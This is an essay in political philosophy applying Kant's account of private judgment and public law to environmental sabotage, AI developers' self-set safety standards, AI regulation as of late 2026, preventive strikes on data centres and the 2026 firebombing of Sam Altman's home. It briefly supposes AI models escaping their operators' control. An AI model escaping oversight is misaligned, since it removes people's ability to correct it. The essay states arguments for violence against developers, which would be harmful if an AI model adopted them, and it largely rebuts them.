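On one view Henrik isn't attacking anybody, because he hasn't touched Anna and probably never will, and her right to her body is a right to keep others away from it. But the innate right is a right to independence from other people's choices, and whether Anna wakes up tomorrow depends partly on what Henrik does with his cigarettes. He can't set his own standard of care, any more than David could when he burned stubble near Eva's barn. This point usually concerns who pays after an accident, but Anna's safety depends on Henrik before any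 accident too.

But not every risk is an attack. Suppose the chance of an explosion is 1 in 10,000 each year, or about 3 in 1,000 over thirty years, which is enough to worry about. Anna also puts Henrik at some risk of death when she drives past his gate every morning and heats her house with gas. If any risk of death were an attack, they could both claim self-defence, she for soaking his crates and he for slashing her tyres. Some risks must be permissible, and no fact about explosives determines whether an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 is too high.

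Sometimes a risk does turn into an attack. If Henrik gets drunk and starts striking matches near the explosives, Anna may knock him over, because he is about to injure her just as if he were about to punch her. It doesn't matter much that he means no harm, although Ferzan observes that the law has never fully settled whether people may kill an innocent attacker. Anna could defend herself even if the council had licensed the cellar, because a licence to store explosives doesn't oblige her to let him set them off.

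As long as the crates are only standing there, however, Anna has time to call the fire inspector or ask a court for an order. The inspector may say that the crates must go, or that they may stay behind a steel door. Either answer will bind both neighbours, and neither will have decided alone how much danger the other must live with. If Anna breaks in instead, she enforces her own standard of safety, and so fails the second test even if the inspector would have agreed with her.

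If there is no inspector, the case becomes much harder. Anna can't wait for Henrik to light a match, since she may be asleep when he does. On Ripstein's reading, she may judge for herself whether she is under attack. She could reasonably decide that forty kilos of explosives beside her bedroom is an attack, and Henrik could just as reasonably decide the same about a woman breaking into his cellar with a crowbar. Risks can therefore bring honest people into conflict even when nobody has tried to hurt anyone. Since this conflict doesn't depend on who owns the cellar, it is probably the best reason for thinking that people would need public law even if they had no property to protect.

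### Arridge's defence of sabotage

Arridge (2023), in *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*, applies the ethics of self-defence to a risk that affects nearly everyone. The article is about ecotage, which means deliberately destroying property for environmental ends. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Runaway climate change will severely harm many present and future people.
2. Some agents, such as large oil companies, culpably and wrongly contribute an enormous amount to it.
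3. Those who culpably and wrongly harm others become liable to defensive harm that is effective and proportionate.
4. Victims, and people acting on their behalf, may inflict such harm unless something else counts decisively against it.
5. Sabotage can be an effective and proportionate way to stop or slow what these companies do.

A person is liable to a harm, in this sense, if they have no complaint against whoever inflicts it. If Bob is about to break your arm for no reason, you may break his little finger to stop him without wronging him, but you may not kill him. Arridge concludes that ecotage is justified *pro tanto*, meaning that there is a real justification for it which other considerations can outweigh. These considerations include the risks that an explosion injures bystanders, that the public turns against the climate movement, or that a rise in oil prices hurts the poor.

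The case against the companies is serious. Arridge says that oil companies funded much of the early climate science and then used what they learned to plan for higher sea levels around their rigs. A Kantian can accept all of this, just as Kant accepts that Ben owes the money, because the disagreement is about who may act on such claims.

Arridge doesn't require the harm to be imminent, and relaxes the usual rule that defenders must choose the least harmful means that would work. In the article's example, you could stop an attacker by hitting him hard or by tickling his cheek with a feather, because he is extremely ticklish. You may hit him, because you couldn't have known about the feather and it might not have worked. Arridge suggests that peaceful protest may be like the feather, a gentler method that is less likely to succeed. But the person under attack has a second or two to choose,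 while someone planning to blow up a pipeline has months, so lack of time doesn't excuse the bombing as it does the punch. Even if peaceful methods are less likely to work, that doesn't give the saboteur authority, just as no one gained the authority to take the money from Ben's drawer because reasoning with him was less effective.

Arridge expects sabotage to work in two ways. Wrecking a pipeline stops the oil in it from flowing, which is at least something like stopping an attack. But sabotage is also supposed to make investors afraid to build the next pipeline, and a German group that Arridge quotes calls itself "the investment risk". People who destroy property for this reason are trying to deter investors, as a state tries to deter polluters by fining them. This is close to what Siegel means by vigilantism, a political initiative that aims at an immediate shift of power in line with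 a political vision.

The greatest difficulty for a Kantian is that so much of the argument is open to dispute. Somebody has to decide whether the emissions from a litre of petrol belong to the company that sold it or to the driver who burned it. Arridge reasonably assigns them to the company, because large companies had the power to change course and individual drivers didn't. But the article also lists puncturing the tyres of large cars as a possible act of ecotage, and leaves readers to decide how far the argument applies to individuals. A reader who decides that it applies to Ben will let down his tyres, and Ben, who drives his mother to hospital in that car, will disagree. Like the question of how many crates Henrik may keep, the question of how much each person may emit needs one answer for everybody, and neither the saboteur nor the oil company is entitled to give it.

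Protesters against the Iraq war, charged with criminal damage and trespass at military bases, argued that they had used reasonable force to prevent a crime, namely a war of aggression. According to *R v Jones* (2006), a case summary published by the London solicitors' association LCCSA, they could not rely on this defence because aggression was not a "crime" within the meaning of the relevant English statute. The ruling depended on the statute's wording and doesn't show that the war was lawful. But it illustrates the Kantian point that public law also determines which wrongs private people may use force to prevent.

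This answer to Arridge assumes that the people in danger have somewhere to take their complaint. A saboteur in Texas can vote, sue and campaign, even if she expects to lose, but a farmer in Bangladesh whose fields are going under water can't vote in Texas and may find no court with authority over both him and the company. On Ripstein's reading of Kant, people who have no common judge may decide for themselves whether someone is attacking them. The farmer would still have to show that the company is threatening his body and not just his land, and that wrecking one pipeline would help protect him. That would be difficult, but a Kantian can't simply tell him to wait for a ruling when no court will give one.

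## AI developers' own judgment of risk, and where public law runs out

Henrik decided for Anna as well as himself that forty kilos of explosives were safe in his cellar, but she could at least call the fire inspector. Companies that build the most capable AI systems make similar decisions for far more people, often under rules they wrote themselves.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

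That same month its rival Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, meaning that AI research speeds up because AI systems do more of it. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A few days earlier, the independent evaluator METR had estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers speed up.

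Kant's argument is meant for careful people, and both companies look careful here. OpenAI gave up a release, and Anthropic applied its threshold without waiting for proof. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided what counted as falling short. Anthropic chose the threshold, judged that it had reached that threshold, and decided which evidence the public could read. METR resembles the friend Clara might ask to arbitrate. It may be honest and expert, but Anthropic gave it access and doesn't have to accept its findings.

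### Where the comparison with Clara fails

Neither company was enforcing a right. Clara made Ben hand over money because she had concluded that he owed it, but a developer that trains a model doesn't make anyone hand over anything. It might compare itself to the shopper who bought the last quart of milk and claimed no authority over anyone.

That seems correct for some effects of AI. A translator who loses her customers to a chatbot is in much the same position as John when Sam opened a cheaper shop next door. But if a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, or could escape its operators' control, it puts people's bodies at risk as well as their business. A better comparison is David, who burned stubble near Eva's barn and wasn't entitled to set his own standard of care.

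So only part of the case against Clara applies to AI developers. A private party, whether a farmer or a company, still can't set by its own judgment how much danger others must put up with. But the premises about coercion don't apply, because the developer coerces nobody. Ripstein's account of reasonable care concerns people like David, and extending it to AI developers is an inference he doesn't draw.

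The inference supports only a limited criticism of the developers. David has to decide how much bare earth to leave before he lights the fire, since no judge will decide it for him beforehand. He does nothing wrong by using his own judgment, but he goes wrong if he insists afterwards that 5 metres was enough because he thought it was. Similarly, a company may set internal safety standards, and it is better if it does, but it would claim an authority it doesn't have if it held that meeting those standards settles what it owes to everybody else.

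A company might also argue that its rivals will go ahead if it holds back. Kant's point about assurance doesn't support this argument, because it covers only acquired rights. A developer can't excuse a danger to people's lives by pointing to a less careful competitor, just as David can't justify swinging his scythe at Eva by saying he suspects everyone else in the valley will.

### Lazar on governing through AI

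The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a related criticism of private power without relying on Kant. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't shape yours. People with such power govern when they settle, implement and enforce the norms that determine how an institution functions. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, applies this to ChatGPT's refusals, which developers describe as aligning the model with human values. Lazar grants that this is partly true but thinks the developers are also governing their users.

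Lazar argues that power exercised through AI would be a concern even if everyone used it for good ends, because power over others must also follow a legitimate procedure and be exercised by someone with proper authority. This is close to what Kant says about Clara, who also had good aims. But Lazar bases this requirement on the democratic values of individual liberty, equality between persons and collective self-determination, while Kant bases it on a right that each person has by birth.

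The difference affects how much a company's size matters. On Lazar's account, power is more worrying when it reaches more people, covers more of their lives or affects them more severely, and exposing people to risk counts towards that severity. Kant's argument has no such scale. Clara imposes her judgment on Ben just as fully whether or not she has a thousand other debtors. A Kantian who wants to explain why people should worry more about OpenAI than about Henrik will have to draw on Lazar's account.

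Lazar also thinks that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to find out whether those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. The powerful therefore owe explanations to the whole community, not only to the person a decision affects. Anthropic's redactions are an awkward case for this requirement, because if the company is right that the details would help its rivals go faster, publishing them would add to the danger that the threshold is supposed to limit. A public inspector who could read everything and answered to a legislature would ease this difficulty, but the company's choosing what to redact does not.

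Lazar's account of governing fits users better than bystanders. A woman who has never used a chatbot isn't governed by its refusals, although she may suffer if somebody uses the model to shut down her hospital's computers. Marciniak (2026) also focuses on users in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, arguing that private governance threatens people's rights most when a service is important to them, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. Marciniak's remedies include making it easier to change providers, but this doesn't help a bystander, who has no provider. Her complaint is more like Anna's against Henrik, and it calls for a common standard of safety.

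### Forbidding danger before anyone is hurt

When David burns his stubble, he uses his own judgment first, but if the barn burns down, a court makes the final judgment and can order him to pay.

Applying a standard of care only after harm occurs works badly for very large harms. A company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and nobody can compensate the dead. In the extreme case, no court would be left to hear the claim, so the standard would never apply and the developer's own judgment would be the only one that counted. The Kantian objection to private standards of care is therefore stronger for catastrophes than for harms that can be repaired. This too is an inference, but it only applies Ripstein's premise that rights become consistent through repair to a case where repair is impossible.

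Public law can deal with such cases by forbidding some conduct before it hurts anyone. Ripstein's *Prohibition and Preemption* (1999) discusses such laws. At first sight, these laws are hard to justify on Kant's account. He thinks force is rightful when it hinders a hindrance to freedom, and a developer whose model would never have harmed anyone hindered no one's freedom. Similarly, a man who drives through an empty village at 90 kilometres an hour at four in the morning endangers no one, but the police may still fine him.

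A Kantian can defend the fine with the stubble example. There is no correct speed for drivers and villagers to discover, just as there was no correct distance for David and Eva. The speed limit replaces each driver's opinion about safe speeds with one number that applies to all of them. A driver who ignores it goes back to acting on his own opinion, and he can be fined for that without being accused of attacking anyone.

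The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its most demanding class if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Legislators needed a line that every company could find and every court could apply, even if danger does not begin exactly there, and they had the authority to draw one.

The defence doesn't cover a legislature that bans all software because some of it might be dangerous. That legislature would be siding with the nervous neighbour who wants to forbid every fire. The defence is also available only to a public authority. Anna can't set a speed limit outside her house and fine people for breaking it, however sensible the limit is.

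### What it means when the law is silent

Suppose a company is about to train a model that some scientists consider dangerous, and no statute forbids the training or requires a licence for it. There are at least three ways to understand the lack of such a statute.

Most of ordinary life depends on something like the view that the law permits whatever it doesn't forbid. No statute allows Eva to whistle on her way to the river, and if she needed one, she would need other people's permission for everything she did. Kant supports the view up to a point, because he thinks the innate right includes being free to do to others anything that doesn't in itself diminish what is theirs (6:238). But when people disagree about a dangerous act, they disagree about whether it does diminish what belongs to others, and the absence of a prohibition can't settle that. Even a permission to act doesn't oblige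 other people to put up with the results, as the case of a licence for Henrik's cellar showed.

The reason no law applies also matters. In 2024 California's legislature passed a safety bill for frontier models, the most advanced AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) recount in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. A developer could fairly say that public officials had considered those rules and declined to impose them. That claim would be harder to defend if legislators had never considered the matter, or had debated it for a year without voting.

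On another view, a gap in the law returns people to the state of nature on that one subject. Kant gives two examples in the *Science of Right*. An officer who lets an insult pass is disgraced among his fellow officers, and no court can restore his honour. If he fights a duel and kills his opponent, Kant thinks the state may punish him but may not execute him as a murderer, because in such matters people are "remitted to the state of nature". He says the same of an unmarried mother who kills her newborn child. He suggests the law might even ignore the child's death, because the child came into the commonwealth outside the law of marriage, "like prohibited goods".

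Few readers today could accept this, since the child had no part in making the gap in the law and is killed because of it. If gaps in AI law worked the same way, companies could set their own standard of care, and frightened people could decide for themselves whether those companies were attacking them. The risk would fall mostly on people in neither group. Kant doesn't go that far even with duels. He says that both killings remain punishable, so the courts keep their authority over them, and he blames legislation that is still "barbarous and incomplete".

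That last remark points to a different view, on which the civil condition survives the gap but lawmakers have a duty to fill it. Kant says something similar about constitutions in section 52. Rulers must make the way they govern fit the idea of the original contract, "gradually and continuously" if they can't do it at once. Until they finish, right within the state is in a sense still provisional. But Kant doesn't conclude that the citizens have no state, and Ben still has to pay his debts in the meantime.

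Druzin and colleagues defend a similar legal duty. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that the principle, combined with the human right to life, obliges states to regulate AI if AI might cause human extinction, even though scientists don't agree on how likely that is. Lawyers dispute whether the principle has this status, but a Kantian argument for the duty wouldn't need the principle. Lawmakers would have to set a common standard even if every developer had judged the risks correctly, for the same reason that the village needs a court even if Clara is always right.

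The view that lawmakers have a duty is the most plausible of the three, mainly because a missing statute seldom means that there is no law. Someone injured by an AI system can still sue for negligence, hacking is still a crime, and courts can still hear requests to stop an immediate danger. The view's weakness is that nobody can make lawmakers do their duty. If they delay for ten years, they are in the wrong, but everyone else still bears the risk in the meantime.

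### The law in December 2026

Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the eleven bills had reached the floor of the United States House of Representatives. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported both a lack of consensus in Congress and President Trump's continuing opposition to regulation.

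By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

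Congress is best described as having a duty that it hasn't yet carried out. It would be odd to read its inaction as a public decision that companies may run whatever risks they like, because Congress as a whole has decided nothing and the sponsors of all three proposals think the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. It would be just as odd to say that Americans are in a state of nature about AI, because they can sue a developer in any state.

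The states have not waited for Congress, as LaCasse observes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. The framework has to describe the thresholds that the company uses to recognise a catastrophic risk. Because each company chooses its own thresholds, two companies could obey the statute while exposing people to quite different dangers. In Kant's terms, the standard is still a matter of private judgment, even though the company's promise to follow it is now public.

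The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two proposals. Kant's argument doesn't favour either arrangement in general, because people can live under several layers of law as long as a court can tell them which rule applies. But a uniform rule that replaced California's thresholds with nothing definite would be a step backwards, because it would leave the companies with more to decide for themselves.

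Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced in October, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They add that a licensing law would in effect formalise what the administration already does. This resembles the case of the mayor who made her own rule about loans and then enforced it, though supporters of regulation may welcome it. If no statute fixed the standard beforehand, and officials decide case by case what a company must do, then developers and the public are both subject to the officials' choice. The process could produce very safe models and still not be lawful in Kant's sense.

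The European Union has gone further in legislation. Druzin and colleagues complain that its AI Act, in force since August 2024, doesn't directly address the risk of human extinction, although it does require that people be able to switch high-risk systems off. The complaint seems a little severe, since the Act also makes providers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic risks". In July 2026 an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The claim that silence is permission is strongest here, because legislators reconsidered their own rules and decided that companies need not follow some of them yet. They may have decided badly, but a mistaken law still binds people, as Ben found when he lost his case about Anna's roof.

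### A teacher in Tunis

All of this law belongs to particular jurisdictions. If an American company's model got out of control, Nadia, a mathematics teacher in Tunis, might be among the people it harmed. A court in California might even hear her claim, but it would apply law that Americans made for themselves. If Congress passed all three proposals, the company would no longer decide alone how much danger she has to live with. That would be an improvement, but other people would still be deciding it for her.

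Kant remarks in section 62 that trade has connected the world so closely that violence in one place is, in Hastie's translation, "felt in all". But he gives individuals only a limited right across borders. They may visit other countries and offer to deal with the people there, who may not treat them as enemies for trying. This right gives Nadia no share in making a foreign country's laws. Her protection has to come through her own state and its dealings with the United States, and Kant thinks that states are themselves in a state of nature.

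In section 54, Kant describes the condition of states in the same words he uses about feuding neighbours. Where states have no common law, the stronger prevails. They do each other no wrong by fighting, but the condition itself is wrong "in the highest degree" and they have a duty to leave it. Until they do, a state that believes another has injured it may go to war, because it has no court to turn to.

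In section 56 (6:346) Kant adds that a state need not wait to be attacked. If its neighbour is arming, it has a right of prevention. He also thinks that a neighbour can injure a weaker state merely by becoming formidable, for example by acquiring territory. In the state of nature an attack on such a neighbour "would be warrantable". He traces the idea of a balance of power to this right.

Shell (2005), in *Kant on Just War and 'Unjust Enemies'*, argues that Kant is less averse to force, including pre-emptive war, than usually supposed, and more alert to the possibility of political catastrophe. *The Law of Nations and the Problem of Supranational Coercion in Kant* emphasises that he rejected a balance of power without legal backing as a basis for peace, and wanted a universal legal order. Both readings can be right, because Section 56 covers what states may do while they have no judge, and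 states have good reason to find a judge when each holds such a permission against all the others.

### A strike on another state's data centre

Suppose one country's scientists conclude that a company in a neighbouring country is three months from finishing a model that could escape human control. The neighbour's government disagrees and lets the company continue. The first country then bombs the data centre, killing four technicians.

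Taken literally, section 56 seems to allow a country to attack another whose power has grown formidable. Kant's example of such growth is territory, but a country whose companies had far better AI than anyone else's could be at least as frightening. But this reading permits too much. Any country that was falling behind could attack the leader, and the leader could attack first because its rivals' preparations would threaten it. Each would be within its rights, as Eva and David both were when they met on the dark path.

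A model that might escape control also differs from a growing army because the attacking country fears the neighbour's mistake rather than its intentions, and the neighbour's own citizens live closest to the danger. Kant's remarks on armaments don't cover this. The nearest case is Henrik's cellar without an inspector, where he and Anna could each reasonably see the other as the attacker. Applying this to states is an inference, but it suggests that a Kantian can't simply say that the bombing wrongs the neighbour. He can say that both countries do wrong by remaining in a situation where only bombs can settle the question.

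Others would judge the strike by the evidence for it. Vergara's *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* classifies a war as pre-emptive rather than preventive when unjustified violations of rights are certain, however far off. A model that will be ready in three months could in principle meet this test. In practice, the test would be very hard to meet while experts disagree about whether such systems would escape, so the bombing would count as prevention. The test is useful for a government trying to be honest with itself. But that government would still decide on its own whether it was certain enough, and the neighbour would also decide on its own whether it was certain enough about the threat from the bombers.

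States today are not quite in the condition Kant described, since nearly all of them have accepted the United Nations Charter. Article 2(4) forbids them to use force against one another, and Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves if an armed attack occurs, until the Security Council has acted. Training a model is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading, so the bombing would be unlawful unless the Council had authorised it. The United States and China, whose companies build the most advanced systems, can each veto such a decision. No judge could therefore apply the law to a data centre in either country against that country's wishes.

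Kant limits how states may fight even when there is no judge over them. In section 57 he rules out wars of extermination, and also wars of punishment, because no state is another's superior. He forbids using assassins and spreading false news, since these destroy the trust that a later peace would need. States have to fight in a way that leaves it possible to reach a lawful condition afterwards. So the attacking country couldn't send agents to kill the company's engineers at home. It would have a stronger case for an attack if it had first offered to let common inspectors into its own data centres as well as its neighbour's, and the neighbour had refused. It would have no justification for bombing the competition to keep a similar project of its own ahead.

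### What kind of body could decide

In section 61 Kant proposes a permanent congress of states rather than a world government, though his argument that Frida must submit to a court she can't leave seems to apply to states too. Any neighbour may join the congress, and its members could dissolve it at any time, unlike the United States of America, whose union he considers indissoluble. He admits that without a universal union everything states have won remains provisional, but he thinks such a union would be too large to govern or to protect its members. He therefore concludes that states can approach perpetual peace but never reach it.

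Readers have disagreed about this ever since, with some advocating a world federation in Kant's name and others thinking he wanted only the loose league. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, he gives one good reason for treating states differently from Frida, which is that states already have a lawful constitution at home. Neighbours who force Frida into court bring her under law for the first time, whereas a state that conquers another to improve the world destroys law that already exists. But a league that members can leave at will has an obvious defect as a way of controlling dangerous technology, because the country with the most advanced project could resign on the day the inspectors found a problem.

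Ripstein's reading of Kant offers a middle course, in which states need a court to settle their disputes but not a government with every power. For AI, the equivalent might be a body that decides only which training runs and releases are too dangerous for anyone to carry out. Ripstein doesn't propose such a body. It would at least give Nadia's government the same standing as the developer's government, which neither a company policy nor an American statute can do.

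Current proposals fall short of this to varying degrees. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States and China did not. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Each signatory will still decide for itself what is appropriate, which is the problem that matters most to Kant. By his standards, it is also odd that OpenAI and Anthropic signed beside France and Canada, because those who need a judge can't help to create one by adding their names.

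Later that month the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human control of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). Independent overseers would come closer to a common judge than the Paris signatories do. How close would depend largely on whether they could rule against a powerful country or only write reports about it. Kant gives an example of the weaker kind failing. He recalls that European governments once took their complaints to an assembly at The Hague, and that afterwards the law of nations "survived only in books".

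An agreement with definite limits would also change what states may do to one another. In section 60 Kant calls a state an unjust enemy if its will, declared in words or deeds, rests on a principle that would make peace impossible for everyone, as when it breaks public treaties. He thinks such a breach threatens the freedom of all nations, and that they may unite to take away the offender's power to repeat it, but not to divide up its territory. States that had accepted a common limit, and a common body to judge when someone had crossed it, could therefore act together against a data centre that the body had ruled unlawful. Even if they used the same force as a country acting alone, they would not be relying only on their own opinion of the danger. In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a ban backed by airstrikes, and what he had in mind is closer to this kind of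 joint enforcement than to a lone country's raid.

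## Private force against AI developers

On April 10, 2026, three years after Yudkowsky called for states to enforce a ban, a man acting without any state's authority threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Within hours police arrested a twenty-year-old from Texas, who prosecutors say also threatened to burn down the company's headquarters and kill the people inside.

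The defendant faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder. After his first court appearance, his public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been having an acute mental health crisis and called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The judge considered him a danger to the public and kept him in custody. He pleaded not guilty on May 5. Ward said the defendant had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI, while the district attorney had called the attack targeted (Associated Press, 2026). In June police were looking into whether he had help, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). On July 8 a judge set August 19 for the preliminary hearing, which tests whether there is enough evidence for a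 trial. Ward said that day that the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

Five days after the attack, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of its executives was "going to be killed" and he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest, but San Francisco police had responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Wall Street Journal report *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). In early April somebody shot at the home of a city councillor in Indianapolis, reportedly over a planned data centre. By September officials elsewhere were receiving threats, and police were arresting residents at public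 meetings about data centres, according to *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026).

Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, sets the attack on Altman beside arson and sabotage by anarchist groups in Europe, one of which cut the power to 45,000 homes in Berlin. Lubrano finds no coordinated campaign, only scattered individuals and small cells converging on similar targets, but warns of copycats. In October the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published a study of the record so far and of how new terrorist causes emerge, McCabe (2026), *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*

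### Yudkowsky's case against unlawful force

Yudkowsky (2026) responded to the firebombing within weeks in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argues that AI far more capable than any human would probably kill everyone, and that only law can prevent this. He proposes a treaty that would gather the specialised chips for training large models into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. States would enforce the treaty with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed.

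Yudkowsky argues that although law rests on force, in a well-run state that force is predictable and avoidable. It comes from a short list of sources whose rules people can learn, so someone who pays his taxes knows that nobody will come to shoot him. Such laws may still be terribly unjust, as when a peasant has to hand over two thirds of the harvest. But the peasant can avoid violence by complying, whereas private attackers follow no rules that anyone could learn.

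The essay's other argument is that private violence would not stop AI:

1. A superintelligent AI built anywhere could kill people everywhere.
2. So a halt protects people only if it holds everywhere.
3. If violence removed one executive, researcher or company, others would take their place and buy the same chips.
4. So private violence can't bring about a halt that protects anyone.

Yudkowsky contrasts this with blocking a coal-fired power station, which leaves the world a little less warm even if people build others elsewhere. That is why Arridge's defence of sabotage doesn't carry over easily to AI. Wrecking a pipeline keeps some oil in the ground for a while, but on Yudkowsky's view shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would only slightly delay everyone's death.

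The third step is convincing about a single attack, but less so about a long campaign meant to frighten everyone in the field. Some of the essay's readers suspect that the attacker had such a campaign in mind. According to the criminal complaint, he wrote that if he was going to tell others to kill, he had to "lead by example". So far there is little sign that fear works this way. Ellis and colleagues describe executives who are reconsidering their security and how they talk about their products, but not whether to build them. A campaign would also have to frighten people in every country with enough chips, including countries where the police would deal with it very quickly.

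### Whether violence backfires

Yudkowsky adds that violence damages the cause it is meant to serve. He says movements committed to nonviolence reach their goals more often, especially in states with functioning police. He also points out that some people who want faster AI development had been taunting their opponents for not resorting to violence, which they would hardly do if they expected violence to slow AI down.

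Many groups that are sceptical or worried about AI seem to agree. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, reported that they quickly distanced themselves from the attack. But the evidence that violence backfires is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't help. One reader who had reviewed the research on protests was 80 per cent confident that violent protests don't work and 90 per cent confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40 per cent confident that violent protests make things worse.

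Other readers doubted even that much. Much of the research measures whether people think less of groups they see described as violent, but a group that wins by violence can frighten people out of describing it that way, and historians may later play down its violence. Academics may also be reluctant to publish papers showing that violence works. One reader mentioned that some of the Weathermen, American radicals who carried out bombings, now hold university posts. As another replied, that shows only that some of them had good careers, not that the bombings achieved their aims.

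Most of these doubts concern revolutions and long campaigns. Yudkowsky's claim is most secure for an attack by one person on one house in a city with a working police force. But it is still a claim about consequences, so anyone who thinks their own plan is the exception can set it aside.

### The case for acting without the law

A libertarian can defend force against a reckless developer with Nozick's principle about risky acts, which forbade Clara to take Ben's money on a hunch that he owed it. Training a model that might escape control would violate people's rights unless the model is safe, and the company doesn't know that it is. So the company may not go ahead, and the people in danger may stop it. If states have only the powers that individuals give them, as Locke thought, a legislature that refuses to act can't take away the power to stop the company from people who never gave it up.

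The argument also counts against the attacker. Throwing a firebomb violates somebody's rights unless the target is about to kill people and the fire would prevent it. The attacker knows neither of these things, so by the same principle he may not throw it. But the principle would not rule out an attack by someone who did know both.

Yudkowsky has libertarian sympathies but does not draw this conclusion. He argues in the essay that a product that endangers only willing customers is a matter between them and the company, one that endangers bystanders is a matter for the city or country, and one that can kill people on the other side of the planet is a matter for treaties. The size of the danger determines which public body should deal with it, but the task never falls to individuals.

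Some readers of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* asked what should happen if the law refuses to act, given how much the industry can spend on lobbying. One reader replied that people without recourse will try to defend themselves. In this reader's view, most who do so will be deranged, partly because living without recourse makes people deranged, but no one should hope for sane people to hold back from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone.

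The same critic accepts that predictable enforcement is better than chaotic vigilantism, but denies that only states can provide it. The critic argues that Parliament could legitimately take up arms against Charles I because it was loyal to norms he was violating, not because it was part of the state. States can also be capricious, for instance when prosecutors choose whom to charge. Another exchange concerned the American revolutionaries, who claimed to be defending specific rights that English law already recognised.

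These examples don't help a lone attacker much. Parliament was already a public body that made laws with the king, and Kant himself allowed a legislature to depose the ruler who carries out its laws. The colonists' Congress at least claimed to act for the colonies, which had sent delegates to it. Both sides in a civil war claim loyalty to shared norms, as the royalists did. The critic is right, though, that predictability and statehood can each exist without the other, and this exposes a gap in Yudkowsky's argument.

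### What Kant's argument adds

Suppose a private group announces that it will destroy any computer used to train a model above a certain size. It never touches anybody else's property, it keeps to its rule for ten years, and it has members in every country. Its force is predictable, developers can avoid it by staying below the limit, and it might even work. Yudkowsky could reasonably answer that no such group exists or is likely to, but that answer concerns what private groups can do in practice.

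When people concluded from the essay that terrorism would be acceptable if it worked, Yudkowsky rejected that and referred them to an older essay on why, among humans, ends don't justify means. Kant's argument gives a different reason to reject it. The group has no authority to make its rule, just as Anna has none to set a speed limit outside her house, and keeping the rule faithfully for ten years doesn't give the group that authority.

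The argument also covers an attacker who is right about the facts. Ida, a hypothetical engineer who is sane and careful, has correctly worked out that a company's next model will kill a great many people. She also knows that killing the company's chief executive would end the project for good. Most objections people have raised to the attack on Altman don't apply to her.

Kant would still say that Ida wrongs the executive. His right to his own body doesn't come from the state, and he is asleep when she reaches his house. Killing him doesn't stop anything that is injuring her. If it works, it works because of what other people then decide to do, so she is using his death to direct their choices. This makes the killing hard to describe as defending herself against him, even though his decisions are part of what puts her in danger.

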